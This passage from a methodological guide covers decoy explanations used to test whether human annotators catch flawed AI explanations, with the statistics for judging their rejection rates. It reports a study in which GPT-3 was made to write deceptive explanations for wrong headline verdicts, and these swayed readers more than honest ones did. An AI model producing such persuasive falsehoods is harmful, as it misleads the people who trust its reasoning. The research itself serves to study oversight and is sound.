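A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points in Social IQA and 0.45 in CommonsenseQA, from a little above "technically possible" to a little below "plausible". It also lowered the ratings of right answers, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. People still rated right answers higher on average, but the gap shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 in Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 in CommonsenseQA.

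The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study, so some of the change could reflect different raters or a different form. In Social IQA, supporting arguments also produced no statistically significant shift across right and wrong answers combined (p = .069), perhaps because the rise for wrong answers partly cancelled out the fall for right ones. Comparing supporting and opposing arguments within the new data avoids relying on the earlier ratings. Wrong answers scored 2.81 with a supporting argument and 1.85 with an opposing one in Social IQA, and 2.86 and 1.96 in CommonsenseQA, a difference of nearly a full point on a five-point scale in both.

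Some raised ratings may not be mistakes. Most of the wrong answers in these test sets are unlikely rather than impossible, and after reading an argument people can think of circumstances they hadn't considered. For example, a dropped glass might well bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Participants also rated only the answers, not the arguments, so some may have found an argument weak and changed their rating anyway.

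News headlines leave less room for that defence, because they are either true or false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to write an honest explanation of why each of 28 headlines was true or false, and a deceptive one that argued for the wrong verdict (*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, 2024). They ranked the model's attempts automatically and checked the best by hand, so participants saw better explanations than an unfiltered model would have given. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 589 people who rated headlines, and the 2024 preprint also covers about 600 who rated trivia.

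Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI's verdict and could revise the rating. Of those who rated headlines, 289 saw verdicts alone and 300 saw verdicts with explanations. By the preprint's estimates, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

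Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues think novelty or emotional content may be responsible, as with fake news. A simpler possibility is that someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only slightly when an honest explanation supports it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

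Some of the deceptive explanations had a visible logical flaw, in that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. These raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than the logically valid ones did (p = .02). One sentence in the preprint describes this as an increase, but the negative coefficient and the rest of the passage indicate a decrease. The difference was not significant for true headlines. So people gave some weight to whether a reason supported its conclusion, even when they couldn't tell whether the reason was true. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking offered no detectable protection. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, a little more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation for it.

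Researchers can also get the facts wrong. The preprint's example of a deceptive trivia explanation is the true statement that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash. Its example of an honest explanation is that the box is painted matte black. The mistake may be confined to the illustration, and it doesn't affect the headlines, but a similar mistake in a set of decoys would penalize annotators who knew the right answer.

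### Rejecting nonsense and accepting a fluent error

No one has shown the same people the whole range of bad explanations and asked the same question about each, so any ranking has to draw on experiments that measured different things. Still, the results at the two ends of the range differ widely. People noticed the mismatch when a player's remark about one *Frogger* move appeared beside another move, and they rated the remark lower on every scale. But when GPT-4o argued sensibly for a wrong answer, people found that answer more plausible, even though they knew how the everyday world works. Danry and colleagues' comparison of valid and invalid explanations points the same way within a single experiment, since false explanations had less influence when their logic was flawed.

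Noticing nonsense and noticing a plausible error are partly different skills. An annotator can reject the explanation about the punctual bus because it has nothing to do with whether Ruth was expecting someone. The explanation about the clock makes sense, so an annotator can catch the error only by going back to the story and finding that Ruth never looks at a clock. Someone who reads every explanation attentively, but checks only whether it makes sense, will still accept that one.

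The errors that matter in Claude's explanations in the 2025 study are more likely to resemble the clock than the bus. A decoy about as obvious as the bus would probably not have identified the Upwork workers who accepted GPT-4's mistaken objections in 2024. Annotators may therefore reject every nonsensical decoy and still approve a fluent but wrong explanation.

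## Writing decoys and placing them among real items

Before writing decoys, researchers need to decide which mistakes they want annotators to catch. They can write nonsense by hand, borrow an explanation from another item, contradict the source, restate the claim, or have a program damage a sound explanation. The story about Ruth's bakery can illustrate the pitfalls of each method. The claim is that Ruth was expecting someone, and the sound explanation is "She stayed after closing time and put out two cups."

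### Decoys that people write

Handwritten nonsense can easily be too absurd. An annotator can reject "Purple cups dream of Tuesday" without having read the story, so it is barely a better test than an instruction to press No. A better decoy takes its words from the story and has the form of an argument, such as "The bakery has a counter, which explains why the bus stopped at half past seven." To reject this, an annotator has to notice that the counter has nothing to do with the bus or Ruth's expectations.

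A mismatched decoy takes less work because somebody has already written it for another item. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, used mismatches with Mechanical Turk workers who were checking descriptions of photographs. One paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The equivalent for Ruth might be "He had packed his tools and returned the key", taken from a story about a builder who leaves for good. It reads like a real explanation because it is one, but annotators can tell at a glance from "he" and "tools" that it doesn't belong to Ruth's story.

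Researchers can make the mismatch harder to spot by borrowing an explanation from another claim about the same story. "She has the key and locks up at six" is a good reason to think that Ruth works at the bakery but a poor reason to think that she was expecting someone. The form must then let annotators reject an explanation that is true but irrelevant, which the form in the 2025 study of story summaries did not. An explanation borrowed at random may also happen to fit the claim. "She set out more cups than she needed for herself" could come from a story about a tea party and still be a good reason to think that Ruth was expecting someone.

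A decoy can contradict its source. Subbiah and colleagues give a clear example, a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* that calls Mr. Darcy, a rich landowner, a poor farmer. A similar decoy for Ruth is "She locked up at six and went straight home to cook for a guest." This would be excellent evidence if it were true, but in the story she unlocks the bakery again and stays. Annotators have to remember or reread the story to reject this decoy, so it tests whether they check explanations against their source better than a nonsense decoy would.

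A decoy can fail if it changes a detail that doesn't matter to the claim. "She stayed after closing time and put out three cups" contradicts the story, which has two cups, but three are as good a sign of company as two. If the form asks only whether the explanation supports the claim, an annotator could reasonably press Yes, so it should ask separately whether the explanation is accurate. Adding a detail is also riskier than contradicting one. Saying that Ruth looked at the clock, when the story doesn't mention it, is a realistic error, but bakeries usually have clocks, and some careful readers will accept it as a fair assumption.

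A circular decoy, such as "She was expecting someone because she thought that somebody would come", works only if the form includes a question about repetition. It is hard to keep real reasons out of such a decoy. "She was expecting someone because she was waiting for a visitor on the bus" sounds just as empty, but it connects the claim to the bus. A reader who remembers that Ruth washed the cups after nobody got off the bus may decide that the decoy gives a reason.

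### Damaging a sound explanation

In machine translation, researchers often use a program to make degraded items called "bad references", which are copies of a system's translations with some words replaced by unrelated ones. The same annotator scores the original and the copy at different points in the task, and the researchers compare the two scores. This allows for differences in strictness. One annotator might give the original 40 out of 100 and the copy 15, while another might give them 90 and 70. Both noticed the damage, but the more generous annotator would fail a check that required bad items to score below 50.

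Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *QAScore*, adapted the method to questions generated by language models. Crowdworkers saw a passage with a highlighted answer, along with questions meant to lead to that answer. They rated how easy each question was to understand, how relevant it was, whether the passage answered it, and whether it used the right question word. The same answer can have many good questions, so there was no single correct one to compare them with. By damaging a question, the researchers got a version that was worse than the original without having to decide how good the original was.

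Their program replaced a run of words with a run of the same length from a different passage. The number replaced depended on the question's length. For example, it replaced three words in a question of six to eight words, four in one of nine to fifteen, and about a fifth of the words in one of more than twenty. It left the first and last words unchanged, except in questions of one or two words. Ruth's explanation has ten words, so the program would replace four, and the result might be "She stayed after the northern fishing fleet out two cups."

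This decoy has the right length, but its grammar is broken, so an annotator can reject it without knowing anything about Ruth. Random replacement is therefore a good way to check that annotators read each explanation, but it is a poor way to check that they compare it with the story. If a researcher changes "put out two cups" to "put away both cups" by hand, the result is a fluent sentence that annotators can reject only by comparing it with the story. Writing decoys by hand takes longer, though, and they need more checking.

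Automatic damage can also be too slight. For a dataset of translations into 13 Indian languages, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues altered 20% of the words in a translation (*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, 2025). Their program chose at random whether to insert, delete or substitute words or, where it had a suitable dictionary, replace them with synonyms. "She remained after closing time and set out two cups" has synonyms for two of its ten words and is just as good as the original, so an annotator who gives both versions the same score has done nothing wrong.

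The original also has to be good enough for damage to show. Ahsan and colleagues normally required raters to score good translations above bad ones, but they waived this for Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri because they expected the supposedly good translations to be barely better than the bad ones. Translation systems have had little text in these languages to learn from. Explanations pose the same problem if the model that wrote them is weak, so researchers should damage only explanations that experts have already approved.

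A poor system can produce decoys, so nobody has to damage good items deliberately. Ali, Lopes Cardoso and Sousa-Silva (2024), in *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings*, evaluated translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. They took their control items from a translation model that supported a different variety of the language. The model usually translated badly but used similar-looking words, which could mislead an inattentive rater. An old or small language model might also supply decoy explanations, and its mistakes would probably look more natural than random substitutions. But some of its explanations would be correct, so somebody would have to check every one.

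### How often experts catch planted nonsense

Professional annotators can miss even random words. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) inserted some into English-to-German translations. In their example, given in English, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The annotators were translators, other bilingual speakers and specialists in marking translation errors. Each saw both the original and altered translations within the same set of 100 segments (short passages of text).

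The study compared two protocols. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also classify each error by type, and a formula calculates the score by subtracting five points for each major error and one for each minor one. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, later tried a version of ESA in which a language model had already highlighted likely errors. They deliberately left the planted errors unhighlighted.

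| What the annotator did | ESA | MQM | ESA with AI highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the original above the damaged copy | 86% | 78% | 76% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged copy | 54% | 70% | 61% |
| Marked the planted error itself | 56% | 76% | 71% |

With ESA, annotators gave the damaged copy a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%. Kocmi and colleagues point out that an ESA annotator who notices an error can lower the score without marking it. In MQM the score depends entirely on the marks, and the two figures are close together. Different people used each protocol, which may explain some of the gap between ESA and MQM.

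The 86% is also less impressive than it looks. An annotator who missed the damage would still score the original higher about half the time by luck. If n is the share of cases in which annotators noticed the damage, and ties are rare, then

share scored correctly = n + (1 − n) / 2,

and a result of 86% means that n is 72%. By contrast, an annotator is unlikely to mark two random words as an error by luck.

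How hard a decoy is depends partly on what annotators have to do to reject it. They can press No on a form or lower a score with only a sense that something is wrong, but picking out the faulty point in a long explanation is harder. Researchers should decide what counts as a rejection before they collect answers, because the same annotators could appear to catch most of the decoys under one definition and barely half under another.

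### Testing a decoy before using it

The person who wrote a decoy is a poor judge of whether it is clearly wrong. A safer test is to mix the decoys with real explanations, give them to several experts who don't know which are which, and keep only the decoys that every expert rejects. Hata and colleagues checked their decoys by hand, because workers might otherwise fail the check because of an ambiguous description.

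Annotators may disagree even about items written to be clear. In another part of their 2025 study, Subbiah and colleagues had Claude write objective claims about stories, each meant to be either plainly faithful or plainly unfaithful. All three annotators agreed on only 56% of these claims, compared with 27% of the claims Claude had written to be debatable. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements over the objective claims to annotators' mistakes. But they also found that some of the supposedly debatable claims contained an obvious inconsistency, which made them easier than intended. Researchers who use a language model to write decoys therefore can't assume that the decoys will be as easy or as hard as they requested.

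The experts should also check whether the decoy would be acceptable on some reasonable reading. Survey designers have had this problem with absurd statements that every attentive person is supposed to reject. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud while answering such items, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", and people occasionally gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. This happened much more often with some items than with others, and items that researchers had developed for the purpose tended to work better than improvised or borrowed ones.

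Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for the research company CloudResearch, describe some of the reasons attentive people fail attention checks. A person paid every two weeks might agree with a statement about being paid every two weeks by leprechauns because the part about the pay is true. Some participants didn't know what "parabanjology" was but didn't want to rule it out because it sounded interesting. A researcher who dropped these people would have lost good data. Rosenzweig and colleagues recommend direct instructions, or questions that are short, simple and "hard to reason around". Decoys can't be instructions, but they can be short and contain a single fault.

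The decoy about Ruth's bus has the same weakness as the leprechaun example. "She washed the cups afterwards, which shows that the bus was on time" draws a silly conclusion, but a generous reader might think that Ruth washed the cups because her guest wasn't on the bus, which is a good reason to believe that she was expecting someone. The decoy about the bakery's counter is safer because neither half of it is evidence for the claim.

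One way to find such readings is to ask a colleague to defend each decoy as well as possible. Subbiah and colleagues' list of reasons why readers disagree about a claim can serve as a checklist:

- A word or phrase has more than one reasonable meaning.
- The claim includes a small detail that the story doesn't state but that many readers would assume.
- The claim leaves out a step in how one event caused another.
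- The claim states as fact something that the story only hints at or deliberately leaves open.

The decoy about the bus fails because it skips a step, and an explanation that mentions a clock fails because it assumes a detail. Subbiah and colleagues also set aside a few claims because the story was too confusing. A decoy can't be clearly wrong about a confusing story, so researchers should choose items with clear sources.

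A decoy also has to resemble the real items in length, style and fluency. Language models tend to write polished, complete sentences, so a blunt six-word remark would stand out among their explanations. Researchers can check for such differences by showing someone the explanations without the stories and asking which are decoys. If that person does better than chance on mismatched or contradictory decoys, the wording is giving them away. This test doesn't work for nonsense or circular explanations, whose faults are visible without the story, so researchers have to compare their length and style with those of the real items directly.

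Survey researchers can use ready-made check questions. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes two scales designed not to alert people to a check, and an open database of more than 660 items that includes both scales. A decoy explanation depends on the material it explains, so researchers can rarely take one from such a database and usually have to test their own.

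A small pilot can then show how difficult the decoys are. Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* found failure rates from below 1% to well over 50% in a survey that included many kinds of attention check. It also notes that a check that is too hard can flag good respondents, while one that is too easy lets poor data through. Researchers can't tell from the failure rate alone whether the right people are failing. Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that every type of check they examined was related to measures of attention, but that the most common type was very poor at separating attentive participants from inattentive ones. Researchers should therefore include in the pilot some annotators they already know to be careful, because a decoy that those annotators accept is probably flawed.

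### How many decoys to include

The number of decoys depends on how precisely researchers want to know the rejection rate and how large a share of the work they can give to decoys. Published shares are hard to compare because many studies count other checks in the same total. For example, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, had crowdworkers listen to sets of 100 translations. About 20% of each set were quality checks, but some of these were exact repeats, which test consistency and are no worse than the originals.

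| Study | All checks | Deliberately bad items |
|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | 12 per 100 segments | 12 |
| Haq and colleagues | about 20 in 100 | fewer than 20 |
| Ji and colleagues | 9 in 20 | 6 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | 4 in 44 | 2 |
| Hata and colleagues | 3 in 58 | 3 at most |

The four checks in the study of Indian languages were a good translation, a bad one and a repeat of each, so only about 5% of the items were bad. But raters had to rate at least 3,000 items to qualify for payment, which would include about 136 bad ones. At the same share, an annotator who rates only 20 explanations would see one decoy, so short tasks need a higher share than long ones.

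### Order and repetition

Decoys should appear at random positions, in a different order for each annotator. If they always come at the end of a batch, annotators can learn where to expect them. The number of decoys per batch should also vary. If there is always one, an annotator who does several batches may work this out and relax after finding it.

A degraded copy should be placed some distance from its original. If the two are next to each other, the annotator can find the damage by comparing them, without using the source. Ji and colleagues shuffled their 20 questions fully, but all 20 concerned the same passage, so the two versions were never far apart, which may have made the damage easier to see. In the audio study, Haq and colleagues prevented people from returning to earlier segments, so nobody could hear a damaged copy and then change the original's rating.

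Every annotator whose ratings count should judge some decoys, whatever they answered earlier. The 2025 study of story summaries had missing answers that the researchers could have avoided by having everyone judge the decoys, including people who preferred the original claim.

No annotator should see the same decoy twice, since the second answer may come from memory. Hata and colleagues prepared 11,290 different checks so that workers couldn't memorise them. Their 1,134 workers averaged about ten tasks each, with three checks per task, and some did far more. Workers also talk to one another on forums, so if everyone receives the same decoy, some could hear about it before they see it.

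If researchers use a new decoy every time, though, only one person sees each decoy, and they can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from the annotator's mistake or a flaw in the decoy. It is better to show each decoy to several people and give each person a different selection. If most of the people who see a decoy accept it, it probably has a reasonable reading that the experts overlooked.

### Suspicion and feedback

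Decoys can change how people judge the real items around them. In one of Zouhar and colleagues' checks, the AI had failed to highlight obvious nonsense. Annotators accepted 84% of the AI's highlights in the document just before this check and 73% in the document just after, which the researchers describe as a slight loss of trust. This loss may be harmless, because the annotators may have been accepting too many highlights before, but it isn't clear from these figures whether the extra rejections were correct.

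A decoy explanation might have a similar effect, since it can make annotators doubt the source of the explanations. The effect is likely to grow with the number of decoys. If nearly a third of the items are absurd, as in the study of generated questions, a sensible annotator may start looking for a trick in every item. Annotators would then reject more decoys, but they would also raise more false alarms by rejecting sound explanations.

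Random placement keeps this effect from always falling on the same real items. It also lets researchers measure the effect by comparing ratings of real explanations just before a decoy with ratings of those just after. A few gold questions with sound explanations will show whether annotators have begun to reject too many explanations. Hata and colleagues included correct descriptions among their checks, such as "An elephant's trunk" for a picture of one.

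Feedback makes decoys easier to spot. An annotator who is told immediately that an answer was wrong also learns that the item was a check, and what the checks look like. Ali and colleagues gave less direct feedback by showing raters an emoji that changed as the share of control translations they had scored too highly passed 25%, 50% and 75%. One of the three raters still scored more than half of the control translations above the limit. There was no group without emojis, so we don't know whether that rater would have done worse without them.

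In an experiment, Hata and colleagues showed some workers a running score based on the checks and told others only whether each task had been accepted. They also set the pass mark at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was 93% to 95% in all four groups, and neither the visible score nor the pass mark had a significant effect on it. But they did affect how long workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and needed 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

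So feedback in that study mainly affected which workers continued, which can improve the data if the careless ones leave. The task was simple, though, and the workers were already accurate. People who are too easily convinced by explanations might learn more from feedback, but their later answers to decoys would reflect that training. Researchers who want to teach annotators can use decoys with feedback in a practice round, then new decoys without feedback in the study.

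### The cost in time

A good decoy takes about as long to judge as a real item. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, annotators spent 52 seconds on each segment with AI highlights, so 12 checks would take about ten minutes. Ji and colleagues' tasks took half an hour on average. If every question took equally long, the six damaged ones took about nine minutes and the three repeats another four or five. The researchers averaged the repeat ratings with the first ones, so the repeats still counted toward the systems' scores, but they left out the ratings of damaged questions. Decoy explanations of stories may take longer, since an annotator may have to read a whole story to judge one, unless the decoy shares its story with real items.

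Hata and colleagues suggest giving fewer checks to workers who have already proved reliable. They studied people who wrote questions and answers about photographs over several weeks or months, and used each worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy at the end. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points for a prediction that treated all workers alike.

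That is a good reason to give annotators more decoys at the start and fewer later, but not to stop altogether. Writing accurate questions about photographs is a different skill from resisting a persuasive explanation, so the predictions may be less accurate for explanations. And if the only annotators who see decoys are new or ones whose work is in doubt, the overall rejection rate will describe them rather than the people who supply most of the ratings.

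## Reading a rejection rate

Annotators in the 2025 study of story summaries rejected decoys in five of six answers, a rejection rate of 83%. Researchers usually want to know how often similar annotators would reject similar decoys, and six answers are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

### The interval around five out of six

An exact confidence interval excludes the rates that would make the result surprising. Suppose the true rejection rate is p and the answers are independent. The probability of at least five rejections in six answers is

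6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

which is 2.5% when p is 0.359. If p is any lower, five rejections would be even more surprising. At the other end, the probability of at most five rejections is 1 − p⁶, which is 2.5% when p is 0.996. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 36% to 99.6%.

Annotators who reject only 36% of such decoys would do at least this well about one time in 40, and annotators who reject 99.6% would do this badly or worse equally often. The interval therefore ranges from accepting most decoys to accepting almost none.

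The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe it as a common misinterpretation to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of being in this particular interval. A Bayesian interval does give a probability for the rate itself, but researchers have to assume beforehand how likely each rate is.

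| Method | 95% interval for five out of six |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 54% to 113% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 36% to 99.6% |
| Wilson | 44% to 97% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 42% to 96% |

The normal approximation, the usual textbook method, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here its upper limit is 113%, which is impossible. If all six answers had been rejections, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have shown no uncertainty around 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones tend to be wider than necessary. The choice among these three makes little difference here, because all of them allow for a true rate below a half.

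*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is stricter and presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, a cutoff that is partly a judgement call. For a decoy check, even a very wide interval is worth reporting, because it shows readers that they shouldn't rely on the 83%.

### Whether careless annotators could have done it

If annotators pick among IMPORTANT, NEUTRAL and WRONG at random, each a third of the time, at least five of six answers will be WRONG with probability

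6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 13/729,

or about 1.8%. But people who label without reading don't necessarily use the labels equally. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as an annotator whose labels don't depend on the truth. In their example with three labels, the spammer picks one label half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the favourite is WRONG, the probability of at least five rejections rises to 7/64, or about 11%. For someone who picks WRONG 60% of the time, it is 23%.

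The six answers therefore can't rule out annotators who often press WRONG without reading, but the real explanations make this unlikely. Such annotators would also have marked about half of the real points WRONG, and the average share was only 7.5%. Even one annotator who supplied a third of the labels and chose evenly among the options would have brought the average to about 11%, even if no one else had chosen WRONG.

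The annotators almost certainly responded to something about the decoys rather than approving nearly everything, which would be the more worrying possibility. If they had marked decoys WRONG at the same 7.5% rate as real points, the probability of at least five rejections in six answers would have been about 1 in 74,000.

This comparison assumes that 7.5% is a fair estimate of the chance that an annotator answers WRONG to a decoy. If the decoys were whole explanations and one WRONG point was enough to count as a rejection, a better estimate is 12%, the share of cases in which an individual annotator marked at least one point in a real explanation WRONG. The probability is then about 1 in 7,000, and the conclusion is the same.

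The calculation also assumes that the six answers are independent. They probably aren't, so the exact odds mean little, but the dependence would have to be extreme to make the result unremarkable. Beating 7.5%, or even 12%, is a modest achievement, since annotators who rejected only 40% of decoys would do so easily.

### Why six answers are worth fewer than six observations

The six answers came from two or three people and concerned three decoys. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, because a careful reader will probably reject every decoy and someone who skims may accept several. Answers about the same decoy also tend to match, because everyone notices a glaring absurdity. A second answer from the same person or about the same decoy therefore adds less information than an unrelated one.

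How much less depends on how closely the answers match. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that grouping makes no difference if the answers in a group are unrelated, while a group whose answers are always the same counts as one observation. If annotators always agreed about each decoy, the study would have only three observations, and even three rejections would give an exact 95% interval from 29% to 100%.

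The usual remedy is a clustered standard error,

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, s is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every pair of different answers in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error increases.

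Clustered standard errors do not work well with so few answers. Suppose that three decoys received two answers each, with five rejections and one acceptance in total. The ordinary standard error is 15.2 percentage points and the clustered one is 13.6, so clustering makes the result look more precise. This happens because the formula treats the single acceptance as a sign that annotators disagree about individual decoys. But with only one acceptance, the other answer for that decoy had to be a rejection, so the data could hardly have suggested anything else. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals for small datasets.

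Differences between annotators can change a study's conclusions. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight AI systems, which gives 28 pairs of systems to compare. Nineteen of the 28 differences were statistically significant when tested across items, as is usual. None were significant when the three annotators were treated as a sample of all the people who might have done the work, because the annotators disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed from one another.

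This matters a great deal for a decoy check if the researchers want to say that Upwork annotators in general can recognise bad explanations, but less if they only want to know whether to trust their own annotators' ratings.

The choice of decoys is harder to ignore, because researchers include them only to represent other bad explanations. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) discusses the same problem in experiments that use photographs of a few people to represent a whole ethnic group. Researchers in that field seldom consider that other photographs might have given different results. In the study of story summaries, one slightly more plausible decoy might have reduced the rejections from five out of six to four or three.

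Readers can't judge a rejection rate without knowing how many annotators, decoys and answers it is based on. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of papers that use human evaluation for long texts, found that 23% of them didn't report the number of annotators and 15% didn't report the number of items. Among the papers that did report the number of annotators, the most common number was three.

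### Tracing the one acceptance

The one answer in six that wasn't a rejection may have come from a careless annotator, or the decoy may have had a reasonable reading that the researchers missed. More detail about the six answers would do little to settle which. Even if the annotator who accepted the decoy rejected the other two, and another annotator rejected the one in question, both explanations would remain plausible. An annotator who accepts a third of all decoys would still reject two in a row 44% of the time, and a decoy that convinces half of its readers would still have an even chance of being rejected by the other annotator.

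With more answers, researchers can see whether acceptances cluster around one annotator or one decoy. Suppose five annotators each judge the same 20 decoys, and ten of the 100 answers are acceptances. If eight come from one annotator, that person is probably the problem. If four of the five annotators accept the same decoy, the researchers should reread it before blaming anyone.

### How many decoys researchers need

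Suppose that annotators reject all n decoys and the researchers want to show that the true rejection rate is above r. If the rate were exactly r, the probability of n rejections in a row would be rⁿ. The researchers can rule out r, and every lower rate, once that probability is 5% or less. Solving rⁿ = 0.05 gives

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n), and so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

This bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the bottom of the range, because researchers worry only that the rate might be too low. It is 61% for six rejections out of six and 42% for five out of six, so even a perfect score in the 2025 study couldn't have shown that the annotators reject at least two-thirds of such decoys.

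| Rejection rate to show | Answers needed if none is an acceptance | Answers needed if one is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. They are developing a commercial test in which job candidates may use an AI assistant. To screen each question, they give it to the assistant five times and see how often the assistant passes by itself. They point out that five failures out of five show only that the assistant's pass rate is below 45%. By the same arithmetic, five rejected decoys out of five show only that the rejection rate is above 55%.

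Researchers should plan for more answers than the minimum, because good annotators make occasional mistakes. Annotators with a true rejection rate of 95% have only a 23% chance of rejecting all 29 decoys, and those with a rate of 99% have a 75% chance. Researchers also can't discard an acceptance and start counting again, since almost any annotators would eventually produce a long enough run of rejections.

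The numbers in the table apply to independent answers. If each annotator judges m decoys and answers from the same annotator have correlation ρ, a standard adjustment is to multiply each number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five decoys per annotator and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and 29 answers become 53. The answers should also cover many different decoys, because researchers learn little about the others if everyone judges the same one.

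### Annotators who reject too much

An annotator who marks everything WRONG has a rejection rate of 100%. AI judges can come close to this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models together caught at least 99% of planted errors, but one of them also rejected between 58% and 96% of correct recommendations, depending on how detailed the accompanying account was. Researchers can detect this only if they also include gold questions with sound explanations.

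Raykar and Yu score annotators with a measure that, for a decoy check, is the share of decoys rejected plus the share of sound explanations accepted, minus one. The result is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses. A negative result suggests that the annotator has swapped the labels. Raykar and Yu square the measure so that such an annotator also scores highly, because the answers are useful once reversed.

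Signal detection theory goes further by separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. In a decoy check, a hit is the rejection of a decoy and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound explanation. The theory assumes that every explanation gives the annotator some impression of how bad it is. Decoys seem worse than sound explanations on average, but both vary, and the annotator rejects anything that seems bad enough to pass a personal threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

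d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is positive for someone reluctant to reject and negative for someone quick to do so.

The 2025 study had no explanations that the researchers knew to be sound, so the real points have to stand in for them. With H at 83.3% and F at 7.5%, d′ is 0.97 + 1.44, or about 2.4, and c is about 0.24. The other rows of the table are invented.

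| Annotators | Decoys rejected | Sound explanations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 83% | 7.5% (real points) | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Suspicious | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.16 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The lenient annotators miss half of the decoys and the suspicious ones catch nearly all of them, yet both groups are equally good at telling decoys from sound explanations. Researchers who looked only at rejection rates would keep the suspicious group and replace the lenient one. They might do better to give both groups clearer instructions about when to reject.

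The value of 2.4 is no more precise than the rates used to calculate it. Over the exact interval for the hit rate, from 36% to 99.6%, d′ ranges from about 1.1 to 4.1. A rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which is common with few decoys, would make d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a common correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of decoys, and does the same for false alarms. Five out of six becomes 5.5 out of 7, and d′ falls to about 2.2 even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

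The false-alarm rate is also doubtful, because some of the real points that annotators marked WRONG may have been wrong. If half of those objections were justified, the rate among sound points would be about 3.9% and d′ would be about 2.7. Some of the points that annotators accepted may also have been wrong, so correcting the figure would require experts to check the real explanations.

Peh and colleagues warn that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For the story about Ruth's bakery, one such statement is "She unlocked a door that she had only just locked." It sounds odd, but it is true and a good reason to think she was expecting someone. An annotator who rejects anything unusual will get it wrong. Researchers need as many of these gold questions as decoys to estimate the false-alarm rate as precisely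 as the hit rate. If annotators accept all 29, the false-alarm rate is probably below 10%.

### The over-claiming technique

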